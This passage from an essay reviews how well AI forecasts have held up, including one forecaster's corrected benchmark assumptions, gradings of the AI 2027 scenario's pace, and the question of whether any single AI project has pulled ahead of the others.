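Second, he had thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, when low scores tend to grow by multiplication. If a score has just risen from 5% to 10%, adding five points per step gives 20% after two more steps, while doubling gives 40%. (Doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100%.) By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

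Mathematics surprised him most. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Armstrong and colleagues had made a similar distinction in 2014, between goals that people reach through steady hard work and goals that need unexpected ideas. They thought only the first kind could be forecast well, and gave the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, as an example of the second. The distinction is reasonable, but it did not justify assuming that AI would take a long time to produce new insights.

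Extrapolating trends did not give the best forecast on every question. Todd guessed that the leading companies would have combined revenue of $225 billion at the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, though someone who looked only at the benchmarks could easily have expected one.

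### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own research. Its authors intended it as a plausible path, somewhat faster than their median expectations. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. If a change takes six months in the story and eight in reality, for example, real progress is at 75% of the story's pace.

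A grading of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as forecast. AI 2027 predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The overall estimate depends on the averaging method. Averaging the predictions individually instead of in groups gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

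In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase could come from their dropping older items, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions. They considered their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, since the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which it does in the story.

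Outsiders have broadly agreed that the story is on track but running late. *AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 had only early evidence, and 9 were not yet testable. The success rate is 26% if only confirmed predictions count as successes, 51% if those ahead or on track also count, and 87% if the last two groups are then excluded from the total. The tracker is not fully independent, because its creator uses the authors' own grading as one reference point. He found that most predictions about ability were late but several about danger came early, including one that a model trained to write code would also become a skilled hacker.

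FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped with the original *AI 2027* timelines, and its own forecasts were more conservative than the scenario's. Its *AI 2027 Update* calls some of the parallels between the scenario and real events "scarily close", but notes that a story is hard to score because nobody can count how many details it got right. The update's author moved his median date for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers only from 2032 to 2031.

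The scenario combines extrapolated trends in computing power and task length, a causal model of AI speeding up research, and judgment about how to turn the results into a story, so its record cannot be credited to any one method. Its authors now check whether events are keeping pace with the scenario and move the later dates accordingly. At 75% of the original pace, the scenario's Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

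In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This was very unlikely under their newer AI Futures model, so on this point the older scenario did better than the more careful model. Progress was behind the scenario on many other measures, and a single figure for its overall pace hides that difference.

### Pace and locality

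The benchmark scores in these tables are the best achieved by any company. A forecaster could predict all of them correctly without knowing how far the leader was ahead of the next company. The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky was largely about that gap, and few people have made scorable forecasts about it.

The few comparisons of AI forecasts with actual events are mostly evidence that no single project has pulled away from the others so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027 by extending trends in computing and algorithms. It finds three of eight major predictions on track and one clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade. *AI 2027* predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind the American leader in mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues measured a gap of about four months, though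 they suspect the true gap is larger. All these comparisons were made before any AI could run its own research.

AI systems may soon forecast better than people, but they face the same shortage of relevant cases. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). People who extend trend lines had long expected AI to pass the best humans in 2026 or 2027, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander 2026). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) says researchers now need to learn how this skill declines on less familiar kinds of question, including conditional ones such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasting locality means answering a conditional question about how far ahead a company would get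 if its AI took over all its research, and nobody can score the answers until some company reaches that point.
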